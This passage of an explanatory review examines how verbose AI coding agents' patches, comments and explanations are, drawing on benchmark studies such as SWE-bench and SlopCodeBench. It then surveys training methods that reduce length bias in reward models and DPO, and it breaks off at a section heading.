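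A better experiment would have one model attempt each task many times under several limits on its reasoning. The researcher would compare passing solutions to the same task, because a low limit could otherwise leave mostly easy tasks in the sample. Comments and executable lines would be counted separately. If only the comments grew with longer reasoning, the researcher could check whether they repeated phrases from that reasoning. If the model instead wrote more comments when its reasoning was limited, it may have been using them to work out the solution.

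## More code than the task needs

Both versions of the pagination fix pass the same tests, so test results can't reveal surplus code. Researchers have to measure it by comparing an agent's code with something else, such as the patch a human wrote for the same task.

### Agent patches and human patches

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks taken from real issues in open-source Python projects. On September 1, 2026, the leading model solved 97% of them, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). At that level, the success rate is little help in judging which leading model is better, but their patches can still differ in size.

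In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' successful patches with the human ones. They first removed new files, test changes and non-Python files from both patches, so that a script written to reproduce the bug, for example, wouldn't count as bloat. They called an agent's patch bloated if it then had more than 1.5 times as many characters as the human patch.

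Agents' patches were consistently longer on average. For every model, more than 15% of successful patches were bloated. More recent models tended to have a higher average ratio and a larger share of bloated patches, but the average ratio had little relation to how many tasks a model solved.

An average of ratios can exaggerate the difference. If one agent patch is twice as long as the human patch and another is half as long, the average is 1.25, although neither side tends to write more. Many of the fixes are also tiny. Epoch AI reports that fixes an experienced engineer could make within 15 minutes average five changed lines, so three extra lines of similar length would pass the 1.5 threshold. Two human programmers would sometimes differ by that much. A count of the agent patches less than two-thirds as long as the human ones would help show whether the large differences went mostly in one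 direction.

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, counted changed lines instead of characters. All 28 repair systems they examined changed more lines than the developers had, with a median of 122% more. These figures include edits to tests and scripts for reproducing bugs, which can make up most of the changed lines. The four systems that changed more than ten times as many lines as the developers also had the largest shares of successful patches containing such edits. Five systems had no such edits in their successful patches and still changed 18% to 98% more lines than the developers, which is probably a better estimate of the excess in the program itself.

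Luo and colleagues also found that the 12 systems that solved the most tasks changed 223% more lines than the developers did, while the 12 that solved the fewest changed 118% more. Wang and colleagues found little relation between bloat and success, but they ran every model in the same simple agent program and excluded test edits. The systems Luo and colleagues compared differed in many other ways. For instance, those that revised their patches repeatedly made much larger changes than those that didn't.

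### What the extra code does

Wang and colleagues asked two LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why successful patches were longer than the human ones. The judges could give several reasons for one patch, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The examples apply the categories to the pagination fix:

| Cause | Share of longer patches | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | about 60% | Storing the item count in a variable used once |
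| Scope creep | 50–65% | Reformatting other functions in the file |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Checking a value that the caller has already checked |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | A comment that restates each line |
| Over-engineering | about 10% | A configurable pagination class |

Documentation causes less of the excess code than verbose implementation does, so a rule against comments would leave most of the excess. Scope creep needs a different remedy from verbose implementation, because an agent can write an unrequested feature concisely.

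Under their instructions, the judges had to assume that the human patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and give at least one reason for the extra length, so they could not answer that the longer patch was better. Suppose no caller of `page_count` checks `per_page`. With 45 items and a page size of −20, the function returns −2 pages. An agent that adds a check for this has improved the program, but if the human patch has no such check, then under these instructions the judges should label the agent's check overly defensive.

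Human patches aren't always minimal either. To find concise training examples, Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to screen 11,821 developer patches from the SWE-bench training data. It classified only 4,109 (35%) as minimal and free of certain common kinds of excess. If the human patches in SWE-bench Verified are similar, the ratio understates how much an agent could cut.

An assistant's patch and the human patch may not do the same thing, even if both pass the tests. In a separate comparison by Wang and colleagues, both judges found at least one difference in behavior in 57% of the successful patches. About a third of patches handled edge cases differently, and around 20% lacked something that the human patch provided. A patch can therefore be short because it is incomplete. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed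 were incorrect.

### When the smallest fix is known

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, created bugs themselves instead of relying on human patches. They made one or two small changes to each of 400 short, working Python functions so that it failed its tests. Undoing those changes gives a fix that is known to work and never touches more than two lines. In one example, the known fix changes a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and handling for missing values. Its version passed the same five tests.

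To measure the excess, Zhu and colleagues removed comments and formatting differences and split the code into its keywords, names and symbols. They counted how many of these units someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the buggy function into the model's fix, and divided by the number of units in the longer version. They then subtracted the same figure for the known fix:

excess = distance(buggy code, model's fix) − distance(buggy code, known fix)

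If the function has 100 units and the known fix replaces one, that fix has a distance of 0.01. A model's fix that replaces the same unit and 19 others has a distance of 0.20, so its excess is 0.19. Among fixes that passed, the average excess was 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings when the prompt simply asked for a fix.

The measure matches reviewers' preferences well. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working fixes. When a majority found one fix easier to review, that fix had the lower excess in 94.8% of pairs. A single annotator also read 100 fixes with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 82.3% of those that could be classified. The rest of these were valid alternatives, so a fix can be larger than a known small one without being wrong.

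Difficulty doesn't fully explain the large edits. Errors in the bounds of a slice, such as `x[a:b]`, led to some of the largest (an average excess of 0.353), although models fixed them 87.4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a small error makes the surrounding code look suspect. Among 530 working fixes with an excess of at least 0.5, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks and 63% solved the task again instead of repairing the existing solution. About 35% also changed the function's outputs or side effects, which could break other code that depends on it.

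The experiment also bears on whether long reasoning leads to long code. Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without reasoning, on tasks that both versions solved. Reasoning had no consistent effect on how much a model rewrote. With the plain request, it slightly reduced the excess for most of the models shown but made GPT-5.5's fixes considerably more complex. The tasks involved only short functions, and the measure counts changed code rather than total length.

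### Programs that agents extend themselves

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent has to keep working with its own surplus code, which a single patch can't show. The study tested 15 models on 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets new requirements and has to extend its existing program without access to the earlier conversation.

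In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches code. The tool starts with Python files and text patterns, then has to support more languages and search by the structure of the code. The requirements specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses how to organize it and has to build on that choice as the requirements grow. The agent can't see the tests.

Orlanski and colleagues score a program's verbosity as

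verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / total lines of code

The verbosity score is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged as wasteful or duplicated. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 hand-written rules, such as a rule against variables that the program uses only once. If a 200-line program has 60 flagged lines and 40 duplicated lines, and 20 lines are in both groups, the score is (60 + 40 − 20)/200, or 0.40. The score measures wasteful ways of writing code, but not scope creep. If the agent adds a 100-line feature that nobody requested to this program, with no flagged or duplicated lines, the score falls to 80/300, or 0.27.

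The second measure, structural erosion, shows how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with each branch. Each function has a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and eight 25-line functions with a complexity of 5, the large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each, also 200 in total, so erosion is 200/400 = 0.5.

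Complexity needs its own measure because short code can be complex. Dou and colleagues found in 2024 that generated functions were often shorter than the reference solutions but more complex. Length and complexity can also grow together. On one SlopCodeBench problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, which one shared helper function could have replaced.

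Verbosity rose over the course of 75.5% of the runs, and erosion in 77%. These are some of the averages, with 473 open-source Python repositories for comparison:

| Code written by | Checkpoints with all tests passed | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
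| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| All agents | – | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Human repositories | – | 0.19 | 0.34 |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the human code on average and twice as eroded. Verbosity fell from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5 but rose from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest verbosity of all 15 models, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiment its excess at a high reasoning setting was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. A model that writes relatively clean programs may still rewrite too much of someone else's code, so a developer can't use one verbosity score to choose an assistant for both writing and editing code.

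### How far the comparison with human code holds

The rules for flagged lines partly reflect taste. Orlanski and colleagues based them on verbose code they had observed, best practices and patterns people often complain about on social media. A variable used once may be wasteful, or its name may make a long expression easier to understand. Rules aimed at agents' habits will also tend to flag more in agents' code than in human code, and may miss other kinds of waste in human code. According to the project page for SCBench, the benchmark's short name, "slop" refers to surface patterns and doesn't imply a judgement of overall quality.

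Lines flagged by the rules can account for most of a score. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by the benchmark's funder, lists 24.9% of GPT-5.5's lines as flagged and 4.7% as duplicated, for a combined 26.9%. The paper reports 32% for the same model, so the two sources probably calculated the score differently.

Agents became more verbose over the course of their runs, mostly by repeating code. Duplication grew by 96%, while the density of rule violations grew by only 0.3%, so the increase in verbosity depends less on taste.

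Duplication can also be deliberate. The human-written repository for Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. But only 18 of the 473 repositories exceeded the agents' average, and small hobby projects had almost the same verbosity as major ones (0.21 and 0.19).

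The human programmers were also maintaining projects over months or years, often for other people to use, while the agents were told only to write a program that fully met the specification. With no reviewer and no request for clean code, there was little to prompt the agents to tidy up. Most of the agents' code also failed at least one test, whereas the patch studies counted only successful work.

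Human code also grows more verbose over time. Among 378 repositories with at least five sampled commits, 68% ended with higher verbosity than they started with, compared with 75.5% for agents. Agents' verbosity rose over six times as fast per step, but each agent step was a whole set of new requirements, while each repository step was the gap between two sampled commits. The difference in verbosity level is therefore more convincing than the difference in growth rate.

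Neither measure is much use for predicting whether the agent will fail at the next checkpoint. The correlation with the pass rate there was −0.02 for erosion, −0.04 for duplication and −0.05 for the density of rule violations. The total number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation with the pass rate, −0.21, and a correlation of 0.50 with the cost of the next checkpoint. Some of this is expected, since programs get longer as requirements accumulate, and an agent has to read more code before making changes.

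## What longer explanations cost and what they give readers

A longer explanation takes more time to read, and it can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary content in 77%. They used the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, so their error rate is not a guide to current assistants.

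The 77% figure may make ChatGPT's answers seem wordier than they were. They averaged 266 tokens, about 25% more than the 214 in the accepted human answers, and a single needless sentence was apparently enough for an answer to count as verbose. The researchers judged 87% of answers to how-to questions verbose, but only 60% of answers to debugging questions, which are closer to the pagination fix.

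Twelve programmers, all but one of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones without knowing which was which. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven blamed their mistakes on explanations that seemed logical, thorough and easy to read. One participant said of an answer, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors.

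The participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. That is roughly two minutes per answer, including time spent testing code and filling in ratings, so they might have caught more errors with more time.

The study doesn't show that length caused the misplaced trust. ChatGPT's answers were also more formal and confident, with phrases such as "this will certainly fix it", and human answers included warnings about side effects more often. ChatGPT answered five of the eight questions in this part of the study incorrectly, so the 35% is weak evidence of how often programmers would prefer its answers in general. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could give one group a wrong answer with a short explanation and another group the same answer with a long one, then compare how many people notice the error and how long they take.

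### Whether developers act on longer review comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 review comments that GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenAI Codex left on pull requests in 341 Python repositories. It reports an average length of 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier dataset of review comments. The 790 looks too high, since the paper's averages for separate groups of comments imply about 670, but even that is more than three times the earlier figure.

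They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or said they had dealt with the problem. By this measure 71% of the comments were useful, and these tended to be shorter:

| Length in characters | Useful comments | Comments not acted on |
|---|---|---|
| All comments, mean | 617 | 807 |
| All comments, median | 356 | 405 |
| Comments on functional defects, mean | 966 | 1,240 |
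| Comments on functional defects, median | 480 | 634 |

The medians differ much less than the means, so a minority of very long comments probably accounts for much of the gap. Cynthia and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to estimate the effect of length with the other measured features held fixed. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of length multiplied the odds that a comment was useful by 0.93. If they used the natural logarithm, making a comment about 2.7 times as long would lower its chance of being useful from 71% to about 69%. For comments on functional defects, the multiplier was 0.86, and the same increase in length would lower the chance from 67% to about 63%. Length had no significant effect for comments on matters such as naming, documentation and code structure.

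The comment's content mattered more. Of the comments that included a code change the developer could apply directly, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Deleting such a change would shorten the comment but probably make it less useful. Citing a rule, naming a benefit or giving an example also helped slightly, multiplying the odds that a comment was useful by 1.08 to 1.14. Comments that combined two types of explanation were useful 72% of the time, compared with 69% for one type and 65% for four or more.

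The 653 comments without any explanation did best, at 84%, but nearly nine in ten of them dealt with simple matters such as documentation and naming, where a request to correct a misspelled variable name, for example, doesn't need a reason.

These features are weak predictors of whether a comment is useful. Given one useful comment and one that developers ignored, the regression would rank the useful one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Long comments may also describe harder problems, much as long pull request descriptions may accompany larger changes. In addition, a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything.

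Developers' replies to unresolved comments suggest that they also ignore some because they disagree with them. In a sample of 470 such discussions, developers said in 112 that the code was deliberately written that way, and in 67 that the agent's suggestion was wrong. Shortening these comments would have saved developers time without making the suggestions correct.

### When more text is worth reading

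Extra text, like the earlier comment about the invoice exporter, can give a maintainer information that isn't in the code. Vitale, Scalabrino and Guglielmi (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a function whose only line is `return sorted(list)`. The function is correct only if capital letters should affect the order.

An explanation can also reveal an assumption while it is still easy to correct. After the pagination fix, `page_count` returns 0 for an empty list. If the agent writes, "I assumed that an empty list has no pages," a developer whose website always shows at least one page can object immediately. Without that sentence, the developer may not learn of the problem until a user reports it.

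The same applies to an agent's plan, provided the developer sees it in time to stop the run. Suppose reading a plan takes 10 seconds and a wrong plan wastes 20 minutes. Reading plans saves time overall if it lets the developer stop a wrong run more than once in every 120 runs. But the plan has to be specific enough for the developer to recognise a mistake, as in "I'll limit the query to 40 items". "I found the problem!" gives the developer nothing to check, and a closing summary comes too late to prevent the wasted time.

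The novices in Figl and colleagues' study preferred commented code, but that doesn't show they learned more from it. A better test of learning would be to give two groups of novices the same bug fixes, with explanations for only one group, and then have both groups fix similar bugs a week later without help. The explanations would have to be correct, and GPT-3.5's answers in 2023 often contained errors.

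An experienced developer loses only a little time to each long explanation, but the time adds up. The long version of the pagination fix has 140 more words than the short one. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, those words take 35 seconds to read, or nearly 12 minutes over 20 such fixes.

### Comments as context for models

Comments may help a model write the code that follows, but heavy commenting isn't necessary for good results. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 88 models on competition programming problems. Two of them each solved about 81% of the problems, although comments made up 0.1% of one model's output tokens and 71.4% of the other's.

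That comparison doesn't show whether a particular model relies on its comments. Pan and colleagues tested this by telling 14 models to write none:

| Model | Solved with its usual comments | Solved with comments forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 44.2% | 42.5% |
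| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.1% | 72.5% |

The losses were statistically significant for the first four models in the table, but not for any of the other ten tested. The three models with the largest losses usually started their programs with a block of comments. They may have used it to work out the solution, or code without comments may just have been unfamiliar to them. Mistral's model wrote 43% fewer tokens with no significant loss of accuracy, so it seems not to have needed most of its comments to pass these tests.

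Pan and colleagues tested what makes a comment helpful by putting the opening comments from three stronger models at the start of four smaller models' answers. Comments from correct solutions raised the share of problems solved by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The researchers then had a language model make one error in each block of comments, such as naming the wrong algorithm, while keeping the length and tone the same. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without the added comments, 70.8% with the correct ones and 48.2% with the altered ones. The gain disappeared for the other three models too.

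Comments written for a different problem lowered the share of problems the models solved by an average of 20.8 percentage points, slightly more than random text did. The models apparently followed even comments that had nothing to do with the task.

Rewording or compressing the correct comments did no harm as long as the specific information about the solution remained. This is good evidence that a shorter comment can be just as useful. Asking the small models to write more comments of their own recovered at most about a quarter of the gain from the stronger models' comments, presumably because the small models often didn't know the solution.

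In these experiments the comments came just before new code. A model that edits a program months later has to work with comments already in the file. Vitale and colleagues tested this kind of reading with over 100,000 Java functions that developers had fixed. They trained two small models to turn the buggy version into the fixed one, with or without comments, and counted how often the output exactly matched the developer's fix:

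| Comments in training | Comments in the test | CodeT5+ (220 million parameters) | DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| No | Yes | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Yes | No | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.8% | 12.8% |

Comments helped most when the models had also seen them in training. In an analysis of which words influenced the output, descriptions of how a function worked had the most effect. This seems to support writing comments that explain the implementation, even though experienced programmers often consider them unnecessary.

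But the comments in this experiment were unusually informative. GPT-3.5 had written them from the fixed code, so a description of how the function worked could reveal the fix. A comment that an agent writes beside its own bug is more likely to describe the bug as if it were intended. If the original `page_count` had the comment "Count only full pages", a later model might leave the error alone. Vitale and colleagues used the fixed code to avoid passing on such mistakes, so their results show the effect of accurate comments rather than of the comments found in ordinary projects.

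Results from other tasks are mixed. Pan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which removing comments improved models' performance on some tasks, and one in which comments that didn't match the code made models worse at writing unit tests. Moon and colleagues' LLM judges also accepted more incorrect programs when a comment said the code was correct. A comment a model can't check against the code may help or mislead it, depending on whether the comment is true.

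### Reasoning length and coding success

As in the math experiments, more reasoning doesn't always help a model that writes code. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models 100 Python tasks and asked them to set out their reasoning in numbered steps. On the 14 hardest tasks, two of the models showed opposite patterns:

| Model and result | Average steps | Average words per step | Approximate total words |
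|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, solved | 13.75 | 44 | 609 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, failed | 8.1 | 67 | 539 |
| QwQ, solved | 4.5 | 42 | 191 |
| QwQ, failed | 6.2 | 30 | 184 |

Gemini did better with many short steps and QwQ with fewer, longer ones. The last column, the product of the two averages, is only a rough total, but it suggests that each model wrote about as much when it failed as when it succeeded. How the models divided up their reasoning varied more than how much they wrote. On the easier tasks, the number of steps was almost unrelated to success.

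None of the six models solved more than five of the hard tasks, so one or two different results could change these averages a lot. The models are also old now, and reasoning that a model writes in a requested format may differ from its ordinary hidden reasoning.

Xue and colleagues then told the models to use fewer steps on tasks they had already solved. The models could often still solve the easier tasks with 10% to 30% fewer steps, but on hard tasks most failed after a cut of only 10%. One model went from seven steps to four and left out reading the input file and writing the result, both of which the task required.

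Some of those failures might have happened without any cut in length, because a model can solve a task once and fail it on the next attempt. Repeating the solved tasks at their original length would show how often this happens. The opposite experiment, which asked for more steps on tasks the models had failed, has the same weakness, since a second attempt may succeed by luck. Some increases helped some models, but success didn't rise steadily with the number of steps.

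People who judged the reasoning found that the most common problem was missing content, especially cases the planned code wouldn't handle. A long explanation can therefore contain unnecessary text and still omit something the program needs.

### What the tokens cost

Code comments use tokens when a model writes them and again each time a model reads them. If an agent reads 3,000 tokens of comments 20 times, they add 60,000 input tokens before any caching discount. This can happen within one session, because each new request usually includes the earlier conversation and any files the agent has read.

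Caching lets a provider reuse work on text it has recently processed, often at a lower price. Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and a cached input token costs a tenth as much. The price of the comments, measured in ordinary input tokens, would then be:

| Use of the comments | Calculation | Equivalent input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Writing them once | 3,000 × 5 | 15,000 |
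| Reading them 20 times without caching | 3,000 × 20 | 60,000 |
| Reading them 20 times, with caching after the first | 3,000 + 19 × 3,000 × 0.1 | 8,700 |

At these prices, caching makes all the reading cheaper than the writing. Readings spread over several days might not get the discount, because providers keep cached text only for a limited time.

Developers can't tell from token counts alone which model will be cheaper. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens than five other models, but its total cost was only moderate, partly because of an off-peak discount that has since ended.

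A human reader's time may matter more than the price of the tokens. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. The comments total about 2,250 words, which would take over nine minutes to read. Most developers would skim them and might miss the one that mattered.

A useful comment can easily save more tokens than it uses. If a model reads 3,000 tokens of comments 20 times, they add 60,000 input tokens without caching. If a failed attempt wastes 200,000 input tokens, preventing one failure in those 20 readings saves more than three times what the comments add. But the saving may come from very little of the text. If 100 of the 3,000 tokens state the requirement that prevents the failure and the rest repeat what the code already shows, deleting the rest saves 58,000 of the 60,000 tokens and still prevents the failure.

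## Changing the training to remove length bias

If a model never wrote the 2,900 redundant tokens, it would save the work of both producing and reading them. Developers can try to train a model to leave out redundant text by changing its preference data, its reward model, the preference optimisation formula or the reinforcement learning reward. Researchers have tested these changes mostly on general chat and mathematics.

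### Pairs that separate length from content

Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data by discarding pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, instead added new pairs by having a language model rewrite existing answers, changing either the length or the content while keeping the other roughly the same.

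In the pagination fix, let A be the 85-word closing summary and B the 12-word message that gives the cause of the bug. Suppose a reward model scores A higher. The rewriting model then produces two kinds of variant:

- A′ keeps the meaning of A but is as short as B: "`page_count` now rounds up, using a new helper function, with explanatory comments."
- A″ is as long as A but has worse content, such as a claim that the function now rounds down.

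If the reward model scores A above B but A′ below B, it probably preferred A for its length. Kim and colleagues make several variants of each answer and call the original preference biased if more than half of the comparisons reverse it. They then add training pairs in which B beats A′ and A beats A″. The second kind trains the reward model to judge content when length doesn't help distinguish the answers.

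The researchers applied this to about 50,000 pairs, using GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting. By their criterion, a small reward model's preference was biased in 47% of the pairs. They retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the resulting 412,000 pairs and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The model agreed with 24.9% of these votes before retraining and 49.3% after. Guessing would score 50%, so the model had stopped favouring length. However, this test doesn't show that it could recognise the better answer.

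The policies trained with these reward models give stronger evidence. RLHF with the retrained reward model produced answers 45% shorter than with the original. On AlpacaEval, with a Llama 2 chat model as the baseline, the raw win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6% and the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%.

The method depends on the short variants keeping everything useful. If GPT-4o-mini drops a warning while shortening A, then B may win because the warning is missing, and the reward model would learn from the new label that the warning was worthless. Kim and colleagues checked the variants' meaning with a classifier, which rejected only about 1% of them. For code, a test suite could check that a shorter program still behaves the same, but not whether a deleted comment was useful.

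### Removing length from the reward

The simplest correction to a reward model subtracts a fixed amount per token from its score. ODIN (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Reinforcement learning then uses only the second. Post-hoc calibration (2025) leaves the trained reward model unchanged. It uses the scores of answers with similar lengths to estimate how much of each score comes from length, then subtracts that amount.

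A fixed penalty assumes that reward rises with length in a straight line. Here is what happens if a reward model actually adds 0.01 per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that:

| Answer length | Extra reward from length | Penalty of 0.005 per token | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 100 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 200 tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
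| 400 tokens | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

The penalty is too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes FiMi-RM, which learns how reward varies with answer length before correcting for the bias.

They start by training an ordinary reward model, bias included. Next they train a small second network to produce numbers that correlate as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. This network receives only the number of tokens in each answer, so all it can learn is how reward varies with length. In the last stage, they continue training the reward model with this loss:

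loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + |ρ(r, f)|

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. In the second, f is the output of the length network and ρ is its correlation with the reward across a batch of answers. To lower the loss, the reward model must predict the judges' choices and keep its scores uncorrelated with f. Training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that the length network can find any remaining pattern.

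The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight fall in some cases. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on Anthropic's dialogue data. They also used each reward model to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and trained a policy on them with DPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer was chosen | Accuracy when the shorter answer was chosen | Mean tokens after DPO | Length-controlled win rate after DPO |
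|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | 62.2% |

FiMi-RM was almost as accurate overall as the ordinary reward model (69.8% against 70.1%), but its errors were spread more evenly. The policy's answers were 31% shorter. With Gemma2-9B, answers were 29% shorter and the length-controlled win rate rose by about two points. The plotted answers had at most about 300 tokens, so the curve could look different for an agent's long reports.

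The correlation covers a batch of answers to different prompts, so removing it may not remove a preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues retested post-hoc calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them by more than their original bias. On grade-school math problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. When the researchers used the calibrated scores for best-of-n sampling, length-controlled win rates fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on the math problems fell by 3.6 points.

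### Prompts that need different lengths

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really prefer longer answers to some questions, in which case the right correlation isn't zero. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, try to keep the useful part of the preference. Like ODIN, their Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM) separates the reward into a quality score and a length score. It then adds some of the length score back, depending on the prompt:

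reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score

The reward model learns the weight w during training. Ideally, w would be close to zero when the user asks for a single shell command and larger when they ask for an explanation of a database migration.

Bu and colleagues compared this with two uniform corrections, ODIN and the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues, on WebGPT's general questions:

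| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where the longer answer had won. The paper calls these pairs "length-sensitive" based only on which answer won, and nobody judged whether the prompts needed long answers. Any reward model that relies less on length should therefore make more mistakes on these pairs and fewer on pairs where the shorter answer won. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern and interpret it as the loss of a shortcut. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that balancing and ODIN removed something useful.

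After reinforcement learning, the policies showed the same trade-off. Answers averaged 261 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 125 with balanced data, 206 with ODIN and 228 with ALBM. GPT-4o rated ALBM's answers better than the ordinary policy's in 37% of comparisons and worse in 28%, with the rest tied. The balanced-data policy won 25% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%. GPT-4o may be biased towards longer answers, which would put the balanced-data policy at a disadvantage because its answers were the shortest.

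ALBM's gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model wasn't consistent. With two other base models, ALBM was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model, though still more accurate than both uniform corrections.

### Changing the DPO formula

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so researchers have changed its formula. The length-penalised version that Park and colleagues proposed aims for the policy that would be best if every token cost α in reward. The implicit reward then equals r(y) − α|y|, apart from a constant, where |y| is the number of tokens. The original reward is therefore the implicit reward plus α|y|, and putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives, for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B,

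P = sigmoid(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] + α(|A| − |B|))

Without the last term, this is ordinary DPO. The term has a plus sign because it attributes part of the preference for a longer answer to length. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair an update proportional to 1 − P, or 0.5. With α at 0.005, that factor becomes 0.27 if the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.73 if it is 200 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was chosen.

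Lamparth and colleagues note that, at the ideal optimum, this produces the same policy as subtracting α per token from the reward. Like the fixed penalty, it therefore assumes a linear relationship between length and reward.

Another variant, SimPO, divides by length and drops the starting model π₀:

P = sigmoid((β/|A|) log π(A) − (β/|B|) log π(B) − γ)

γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Dividing by length turns the sum over tokens into an average, so an answer no longer gains implicit reward just by having more tokens that training has made more likely. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, each token of the chosen answer gets half as strong a push. But the division also weakens the push against each token of a long rejected answer, much as GRPO's division by length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

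A correction for length bias shouldn't teach the model to ignore users who ask for a particular length. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2026) trains reward models and a variant of DPO to treat a requested length separately from the quality of the content. In its preliminary tests, fine-tuned models consistently struggled to follow explicit length instructions.

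### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

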